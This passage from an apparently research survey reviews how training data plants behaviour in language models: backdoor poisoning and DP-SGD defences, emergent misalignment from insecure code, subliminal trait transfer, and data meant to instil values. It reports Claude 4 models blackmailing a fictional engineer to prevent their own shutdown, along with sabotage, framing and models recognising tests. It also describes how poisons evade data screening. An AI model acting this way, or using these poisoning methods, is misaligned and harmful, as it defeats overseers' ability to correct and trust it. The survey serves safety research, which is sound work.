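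Private training may protect a model better in practice than any of these proofs can guarantee. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to classify 67,349 short texts, and planted a trigger that should force one particular label. These are the shares of test texts with the trigger that received that label, averaged over five runs:

| Poisoned records | No privacy protection | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
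|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 records but had practically no effect on one planted with 3,367. It lowered accuracy on normal texts by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by group privacy, which does weaken as the group grows. But at an ε of 1, the formal guarantee for just four records already allows the attack's success rate to rise from 2 percent to 100 percent, so it offers no protection at 67. The low success rates at 67 records are encouraging, but they must come from how clipping and noise affect this particular attack, and a better attack might succeed. Clipping may account for much of the protection, since results at the two values of ε were similar even though the noise levels differed.

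### When nobody knows the trigger

All these measurements require knowing the trigger phrase. An auditor who doesn't know it can't count the models that respond to it, and so can't estimate a true or false positive rate.

An auditor can't feasibly find a trigger by trying every phrase. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^15 possible forms, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the backdoor either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. An auditor who has the suspicious documents may be able to read the trigger in them, but Hu and colleagues cite work in which the trigger never appears in the training data.

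Filters that look for strange text can stop some unknown triggers. Waheed and colleagues tested ONION, which uses a language model to find and delete out-of-place words. It removed their trigger from every test text and kept the backdoor's success rate at or below about 8 percent, regardless of how many records were poisoned. But their trigger was a meaningless string. A file path like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiments looks normal, and an agent may need it to do its job.

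Some methods search the model itself for signs of a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, which would give an investigator a good lead. But none of these phrases triggered the backdoor, so an auditor who only counted bad replies would have recorded zero.

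Knowing the trigger may not be enough either. Hu and colleagues counted occurrences of a fixed command, which is easy to recognise. They point out that a backdoored coding agent could instead add subtle flaws tailored to each program it edits, which would leave an auditor no single output to count. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant this behaviour as durably as the fixed command.

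## Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning data

In 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues came across harmful behaviour that, unlike a backdoor, nobody had planned. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also produced statements that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

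Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never gave such answers.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code in general was not enough to cause the misalignment, and nor was the insecure code alone. The amount of data also mattered. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 distinct examples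 had little effect, while 6,000 had a strong one.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that the teaching dataset was less harmless than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were wrapped in a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on the secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

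### An outcome with no string to match

An auditor who plants a random number in the training data knows exactly what to look for in the trained model. But in emergent misalignment, the resulting behaviour appears on topics far from the training topic. A program with a security flaw doesn't resemble advice about antifreeze, so searching the training data for text similar to the advice would not find the cause.

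The auditor also has to guess which questions will bring the behaviour out. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 25 percent when the prompt included an instruction to fill in a template that looked like code. An audit that used only the standard questions would have passed this model.

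Many examples contribute to the outcome, so each one has a tiny influence. With 6,000 examples, the privacy bound for each example would be even smaller than for a backdoor planted with 250 documents.

The measurement is also uncertain because another language model usually judges the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers with different judges and thresholds, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but innocuous datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic tastes and one about excrement, and 5.9 and 4.5 percent of the coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. A rate of about 5 percent may therefore be an effect of unusual training data in general, so a study that reports such a rate needs a control group trained on strange but harmless data.

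Comparisons between two groups of models are more reliable than absolute rates if the same judge scores both groups. When the judge makes mistakes equally often in both, the mistakes shrink the measured difference between the groups but can't create one.

### Ranking examples by a concept

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a way to trace a model's disposition, instead of a particular answer, to its training data. Ordinary influence functions start from one answer and often pick out training examples that share its incidental topics. For example, one fine-tuned model in the paper answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

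Concept Influence starts from a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The strength of the trait on an input is the product of v and the activations at one layer, written f_v. The influence of a training example z is then:

∇f_v(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This method replaces the gradient of the test error in the usual influence function with the gradient of the trait's strength. For the revenge answer, it pointed to training examples about criminality and conspiracy theories.

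To check the rankings, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, one each of opinions, medical advice, code and school maths. Half of each dataset was sound and half was bad. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained. A judge then scored the new models for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score substantially in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a higher score than training on everything. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 1 after training on the full code dataset and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected part.

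The calculation takes about 20 minutes per 1,000 examples. A crude substitute, which multiplies v by the activations on each training example, took under a minute. It sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, where the text of a wrong sum gives little sign of evil, but it did best on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on all of these conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5 percent ranked safest gave 0.8, with the same score for following instructions. These differences are small on a scale of 100, but they come from data that nobody had poisoned.

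Half of the examples in each of the four constructed datasets were sound, so a method could do well just by telling good examples from bad ones. The datasets therefore leave open whether a method can measure how much each bad example contributes.

### The worst examples differ between models

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ruled out that shortcut in September by using only bad training examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of harmful career advice, estimated each one's influence on misaligned answers, removed a fifth of the data and retrained. For each choice of what to remove, they trained 12 models with different starting weights and data orders. Each model answered each of 44 questions ten times.

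| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

Some bad examples contributed more to misalignment than others, and the classifier, WildGuard, captured only part of the difference. The influence ranking was also informative between its extremes. When the team split the data into tenths by influence and trained on one tenth at a time, the more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment.

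Paulo and colleagues found that compiling one list of the worst examples and using it for every model would work poorly. Two runs of the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Removing examples from OLMo's training data according to another model's ranking usually changed OLMo's misalignment less than using its own ranking did. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families.

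Training on just 5 percent of the data, about 295 examples ranked low for influence, still produced around 20 percent misaligned answers, compared with almost none before fine-tuning. Yet removing the lowest-ranked fifth from the full dataset increased misalignment, so low-ranked examples reduce it when they accompany stronger ones, perhaps because they pull the model towards a milder kind of bad advice. Training on a random 5 percent produced about as much misalignment as training on the whole dataset, so the effects of the 5,900 examples do not simply add up.

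### What retraining can establish

An influence score predicts how a model would change if it were trained without a given example. Retraining without the high-scoring examples is the causal test of that prediction. The test needs a comparison with random removal of the same number of examples, since a smaller dataset might itself change the model, and several runs per condition, because both the scores and the misalignment rates vary by chance. Paulo and colleagues did both, and their results were almost the same when they repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant.

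The check shows what effect a group of examples has when the rest are present, but not which property of those examples causes it. High-influence examples in this experiment tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those properties changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence score. Wrongness and overconfidence therefore explain only part of an example's influence.

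In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) proposed that flawed data amplify "persona features", patterns of activation that represent characters such as a toxic speaker. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026) built on this work in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, where they tried to find out what kind of pretraining text these features come from. Their study includes both causal and correlational evidence.

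They fine-tuned four open models on bad advice, and on good advice from the same fields, and looked for features that were more active after the bad advice. They then added about 30 candidate features per model to the activations of the well-behaved versions, one at a time. About a fifth of the candidates made a model misaligned. The strongest, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" one, produced 62 percent misaligned answers in Gemma 3 27B, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had produced at most 35 percent. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the features can control the behaviour. How much a feature's activity increased during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it caused misalignment, so ranking features by that increase alone would have been misleading.

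The evidence linking the features to pretraining data is weaker. The models' developers have not published that data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open corpus instead. The documents that activated the features most included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. This shows what activates the features, but testing whether such documents created them would require pretraining models with and without those documents.

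The team tested whether fine-tuning on the documents could cause misalignment. Human-written documents, tidied up and paired with suitable prompts, didn't do so reliably. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time. When a language model wrote new prompts and answers inspired by the documents, Gemma 3 reached 10.4 percent and stayed mostly coherent. With answers inspired by random documents, the rate was 4.0 percent. The content therefore mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style, and the experiment can't separate those two. Vetter and colleagues used one fixed random seed throughout, so we can learn little from their statistics about variation between training runs.

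### Clean data that strengthens the poison

All these methods score each example or document. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed that these scores can fail badly when the effect of one group of data depends on another. They found poisoned examples that did little by themselves but created a hidden backdoor once the researchers added clean data.

Earlier work had found that training a model on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book can make it answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only 600 requests for a bird, each beginning with the name Michael and answered with an obsolete bird name. The model then showed the 19th-century persona in 8 percent of its answers to general questions from Michael. When they added 20,000 similar requests from James or Alice, answered with modern bird names, the rate for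 Michael rose to 72 percent and stayed low for other names.

The same thing happened with three other kinds of poison:

| Poisoned data | Outcome, with the trigger present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to speak German | Replies in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Misaligned replies | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other patched digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

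The number lists, which contain no German, are an example of a trait passing through seemingly unrelated data. The cheating answers came with a system prompt that told the model to aim only to pass the grading script, a technique meant to stop cheating from spreading to other situations. That prompt became the trigger for misalignment, and under an ordinary prompt the misalignment rate stayed at about 4 percent, close to the untrained model's rate.

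More training doesn't explain these results. Every training set in the cheating experiment had 970 examples, so the model with the higher rate was trained on only a fifth as much poison. In the number-list experiment, a model trained on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still didn't produce German. In the digit experiment, adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the error rate to 60.5 percent, but adding 9,000 images of other digits lowered it to 6.2 percent. Clean data strengthened the poison's effect only when it resembled the poison and lacked the trigger.

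Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned bird data, a request for a bird and the name Michael always occur together, so either feature could explain the old-fashioned answers. Training favours small changes, and the request is the stronger feature, so the model mostly links the persona to requests for birds. General questions don't mention birds, so the persona doesn't appear. The clean examples contain requests for birds without obsolete names, so the name Michael predicts the old-fashioned answers better than the request does.

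In the regression, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean examples, for which q is 0, leaves L at 0.03 however many there are.

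The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned number lists, without clean data, were enough to teach Gemma-3-4b-it to answer in German, or why the same experiment failed with a simpler optimiser. The experiments were also limited to two small language models and an image classifier, with data that the researchers had constructed. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining, where Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to a backdoor.

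### When effects don't add up

The usual definition of influence gives odd results here because the effect depends on the combination of poisoned and clean lists, as with the XOR algorithm. For the model that answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time, removing either group of lists lowers the rate to 0, so each group has an influence of 72 points. The two influences sum to 144 points, twice the whole effect. If the developer instead tests each group by training on it alone, both have an influence of 0.

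Attribution methods commonly predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual scores, which works only if the examples contribute roughly independently. When they don't, a measurement that is accurate for one dataset can be wrong for another that contains the same examples. An attribution method could also correctly rank harmless bird names as a cause of the backdoor, because deleting those names would remove the backdoor.

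The same problem affects safety screening. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A developer might respond by fine-tuning a small model on each new batch of data and checking how it behaves. Clarke and colleagues' cheating examples would probably have passed that test, since the model trained on them alone gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for the model without that training.

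To detect an interaction between two groups of data, a developer has to train models on each group alone, on both together and on neither, then test each model with and without the likely triggers.

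## Teaching values through training documents

Developers also add documents to make a model behave better. Anthropic had reason to try this in 2025, when its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training data that might stop such misconduct. The researchers could easily check whether a model had stopped blackmailing engineers, but they also wanted it to apply the same standards in situations unlike any in its training, because only that would count as a change in its values.

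### Good answers with and without reasons

They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and mainly measured its average rate of misconduct in three fictional tests, where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The first dataset contained about 10,000 dilemmas much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well.

To improve the answers, the researchers generated new ones with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both versions, but it explained why more often in the new one. Another dataset contained dilemmas faced by users rather than the AI. The users could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant responded thoughtfully when they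 asked for advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, answers with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the tests had improved the test scores without a matching improvement in audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. (The two models differ in other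 ways too.)

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right. Their best evidence comes from the last step in producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent. The questions were the same, so most of the improvement came from the quality of the replies. But rewriting can change a reply's tone, length and thoroughness as well as its reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

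The researchers designed each dataset as a whole and didn't assign examples to training at random. The evidence for their causal claim comes from training the same model on different datasets. When they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, the results were similar, so size doesn't explain the differences. The researchers don't report in the main text how many times they repeated the training runs. A fall from 22 percent to 1 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between datasets could be.

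### Stories without a control group

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model, one that has only been through pretraining, on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. They then used a small, general set of transcripts to teach it to chat. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

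The comparison model wasn't trained on any of the documents, so the two models differed in both the content and the amount of their training text about AI. The researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. A stricter control would have trained the comparison model on the same number of stories about AIs that behave badly, or about another subject.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on roughly 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary text, and another used text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents showing AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

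The test had 4,174 questions that each offered a good and a bad course of action. The team wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions based on articles, and none for the 1,503 based on textbooks. These are the shares of bad choices before any chat training:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
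| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over almost fully to questions without matching documents. The documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate by only 6 points, and didn't raise it at all on questions without matching documents. Filtering also helped, but the filter flagged more than 9 percent of the pretraining data, including neutral text about AI, so its effect can't be attributed only to removing stories about evil machines.

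Each row comes from a single training run, because one run took about 20,000 GPU hours. The error bars cover eight ways of presenting each question but not variation between runs. That variation probably cannot explain the 36-point fall, but it may explain the 6-point rise. Tice and colleagues divided the questions by source instead of at random, so the two columns may differ for reasons unrelated to the documents.

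### What later training leaves behind

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same chat training, including examples about safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text then made bad choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AIs. Those documents therefore still helped after chat training. The model pretrained with documents about badly behaved AIs had done worse than the ordinary-text model before chat training, but did better afterwards.

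Adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked almost as well. After chat training, that model made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had seen ten times as many of these documents throughout. This fits other researchers' measurements of forgetting in pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes training Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion for animals after pretraining, also suggests that what a model learns last may have more influence.

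OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports less encouraging results. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and gave the third no extra documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

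On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On seven other tests of replies to users, the two models trained with extra documents mostly scored about the same, and neither scored worse than the model trained without them. In tests where the models worked as agents, the three average scores did not differ significantly.

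OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, some of the success of Kutasov and colleagues' stories might come from their subject rather than their good examples. The evidence is weak because each condition was run only once, and several of the differences are small and could be due to chance.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But they used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, which could reinforce what the documents taught, while OpenAI's tasks did little to reinforce it.

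### Traits hidden in numbers

All these documents are openly about good or bad conduct, so an investigator who wanted to know why a model had become kinder could read them and make a reasonable guess. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that reading the training data doesn't always reveal the source of a trait. They found that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" through data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

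Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

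Some of the student's answers identify the student as the cat. In one of Nief and colleagues' wolf experiments, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent.

The effect depends mainly on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a direct test in which Qwen and OLMo models learned from each other's numbers. Across three animals and both directions, the largest increase was from 11.9 to 13.2 percent, for dogs. Within a single family, the instruction about cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student acquires a similar vector as it learns to imitate the numbers. A model with different internals presumably would not acquire the same vector.

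These experiments also show why an untrained student is a poor control. Qwen mentioned tigers in 8.4 percent of answers before training and in 2.6 percent after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher instructed to love tigers. Evidently, fine-tuning on numbers can by itself change a model's favourite animals. A student trained on numbers from the same teacher without the instruction is a better control, because the two datasets then differ only in whether the teacher had the trait.

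Subliminal learning is also fragile. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small added set. The effect may not be limited to LoRA, however, because Cloud and colleagues had also found it in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service, whose method is not public. The student that mentioned wolves in half its answers did so in only 12.9 percent when Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening prompt it had seen in training. They usually repeated each experiment with six separately generated datasets, and the choice of dataset affected the result much more than the random seed used in training. Retraining on one dataset many times would therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

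Subliminal learning also occurs with data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight other fine-tuning tasks. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student model almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

### Tracing a trait that nobody can read

Neither a person reading the number lists nor a filter for harmful or unusual content would find anything about cats. Looking for a teacher with the student's new trait can also identify the wrong teacher. In experiments with 30 colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference could strengthen a different preference in the student more than the same preference.

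The training data contains a trace of the teacher's trait, but finding it requires a model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of a trait's transfer to the student depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. An investigator who knew the teacher and its possible traits could look for those positions. The paper also identifies traits from the changes in the student's weights, without using the training data.

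A trait can sometimes pass from teacher to student without a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) covers a method that selects from existing pairs of replies, each with a preferred and a rejected one. The method calculates how much a hidden prompt would strengthen a teacher's preference for the better reply in each pair, then keeps the pairs with the largest increases. Training on these pairs strengthened the prompt's trait more than training on a random selection did, and the effect carried over to other models. Because the replies already existed, the trait came entirely from which pairs the method kept. The paper's own technique searches for prompts that would explain a dataset, and it recovered ones that reflected the hidden trait.

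The practical lesson for ordinary investigations is to record which model wrote each document and with what instructions, because the text alone may not explain the document's effect. This also complicates the results on ethical advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, and the researchers then removed the instruction and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the replies, the same procedure as with the cat numbers. Some of the improvement could come from patterns that only a closely related model would pick up, rather than from the reasoning a reader sees. Training an unrelated model on the same advice would help separate the two effects. Tice and colleagues' results are less likely to have this problem, because six models from other developers wrote their documents.

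### A value depends on the situations in the test

Even if the documents are certainly the cause, a researcher still has to show that what changed is a value. Nobody can observe a value directly in one reply. The researcher has to choose a set of situations, Q, and measure how often the model acts on the value in them:

score of model M on Q = average, over situations s in Q, of P(M acts on the value in s)

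The measured effect of the documents is the difference between two such scores, so it also depends on Q. Suppose model A misbehaves in 1 percent of blackmail scenarios and 20 percent of other situations, while model B misbehaves in 10 percent of both. If blackmail scenarios make up nine-tenths of the test, A misbehaves 2.9 percent of the time and looks much better than B. If they make up only a tenth, A misbehaves 18.1 percent of the time and B looks better.

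Similarly, in OpenAI's experiment, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better in the blackmail test, but the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better in a test of concern for human well-being. Adding questions to either test would make its scores more precise, but it wouldn't settle which model has better values.

Details of a situation that shouldn't matter to a model with settled values can still change its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario when the AI in it had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can describe the values its developer wants Claude to have without consistently acting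 as that character.

Kutasov and colleagues argue that their models did more than memorise the constitution, because the models that recalled it better also tended to do better in the blackmail test. But these models were trained on different amounts of text about the constitution, and more of this text could improve both scores without one causing the other.

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Documents about AI safety contain many scenarios like the ones researchers use in tests, so training on them could teach a model to recognise tests, whether or not it also teaches good conduct. OpenAI says future experiments should control for this. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining predated the publication of their blackmail scenario, so the models could not have memorised it, but they could still have recognised that it looked like a test.

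Testing on a wider range of situations helps. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misconduct, including flattery and deception. For each kind, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once and scored zero if any failed to improve. For all ten, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. These kinds of misconduct are still separate habits that researchers already know how to measure, whereas a value should also guide a model in situations nobody thought to include.

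Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in an account of his team's plans, not the result of a controlled experiment. But his team also investigates what Claude has done outside tests, in situations that no researcher selected, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

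## Which parts of a privacy audit carry over to behaviour

Researchers have planted nine-digit numbers, backdoors, biased instructions and ethical advice in training data. What each experiment can certify depends mainly on what the researchers randomised and how many independent results they obtained. In this comparison, an independent run is a separately trained model:

| Study | Unit randomised | Outcome | Independent runs | What the result certifies |
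|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (secrets) | The planted number, drawn from a billion | Its rank among the alternatives | 1 | The model memorised this number |
| Steinke and colleagues (one-run audit) | Each of 5,000 canaries | Correct guesses about inclusion | 1 | A lower bound on ε for one canary |
| Jagielski and colleagues (backdoors) | Whole runs, with or without k poisoned rows | Whether the model passes a backdoor test | 500 with and 500 without, after 1,000 to set the threshold | A lower bound on ε for one row |
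| Chen and colleagues (habits) | Whole training pipelines | Log-probability of a planted string | 50 per regime | How well the test separates the two regimes, with no bound for any document |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk (ten experiments) | None, since all ten changes went into one run | One score per experiment | 1, plus 1 control | Large effects only, if the experiments don't interfere |
| *f-INE* (opinions) | Batches, with or without the suspected examples | Agreement between gradients | 1 per ranking | A useful ranking, but no bound |
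| Souly and colleagues (backdoors) | Random seeds and the positions of the poison | Rise in perplexity after the trigger | 3 per configuration | 250 documents were enough at every size tested |
| Paulo and colleagues (misalignment) | Starting weights and data order, for each choice of examples to remove | Share of misaligned answers | 12 per condition | The removed group as a whole raised or lowered misalignment |
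| Kutasov and colleagues (values) | None, since they compared whole datasets | Misconduct in fictional tests | Not given in the main text | Which datasets produced large changes in these tests |

The number of models a study trains can be a misleading measure of how much evidence it provides. Souly and colleagues trained 72, but only three for each combination of model size, corpus and dose. Steinke and colleagues trained one model, but decided at random, separately for each of 5,000 examples, whether to include it in the training data. The studies of misalignment and values compared whole datasets or large groups of examples, so their conclusions apply to those groups and not to single documents.

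### Behaviour as evidence of leakage

A behavioural test can still give a valid lower bound on ε because of a property of differential privacy called post-processing. Anything an auditor computes from a model without going back to the training data reveals no more about that data than the model does. Steinke and colleagues use this property to prove a bound on how accurate an auditor's guesses can be.

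The proof is short. Suppose a test F puts 500 questions to a model and returns "flattering" if more than 30 percent of the replies flatter the user. Let S be the set of models for which F returns "flattering". Then, for any dataset D:

P[F(M(D)) = "flattering"] = P[M(D) ∈ S]

The definition of differential privacy covers every set of models, including S, so the limit TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ applies to a test for flattery as well as to a test for a planted number. If F is random because the model samples its replies, the limit holds for each possible outcome of the sampling, and therefore for the average over those outcomes.

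An auditor who finds that models trained on a dataset pass the flattery test more often than other models can therefore calculate a bound on ε from the two pass rates, with the usual correction for sampling error. The bound is valid even if the test measures flattery poorly, as long as the auditor fixes the procedure in advance, applies it to every model, and keeps the judge from learning which models were trained on the dataset. A poor judge usually makes the two pass rates more similar, which lowers the bound. Gupta and colleagues' misalignment rates depended heavily on the judge and the threshold, which is a serious problem for measuring how misaligned a model is but doesn't invalidate this kind of bound.

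Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on emails, with each canary repeated ten times, and had it generate 100,000 new emails. They then audited both the model and the generated emails. For every type of canary, they detected less leakage from the generated emails than from the model.

### Leakage without a change in behaviour

A large ε, however, doesn't imply a large change in the model's usual behaviour. The value of ε depends on the most revealing test possible, which may have nothing to do with how the model usually behaves. Suppose a hospital's model completes an invented patient's phone number in 99 percent of training runs that included the patient's letter and 1 percent of those that didn't. If these are the true rates, ε is at least ln 99, or about 4.6. The model could still answer every other question exactly as it would have without the letter. The Name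 and Shame algorithm of Keinan and colleagues is the extreme case, since it has an infinite ε but reveals only one record.

A failure to find memorised text doesn't rule out a change in behaviour either, so a developer who wants to know about behaviour has to measure it directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, detection of the text canary was no better than chance, but the planted habit was detectable.

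Upper bounds carry over to behaviour. If a proof gives an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0 for adding a dataset, then adding it can make any behaviour at most about 11 percent more likely. But proofs usually cover single records, and a guarantee for one record is far too weak for the 250 documents of a typical backdoor.

### A hypothetical audit of forty quirks

The one-run audit can also work for behaviour if the auditor plants many behaviours that have nothing to do with one another. Here is a hypothetical design:

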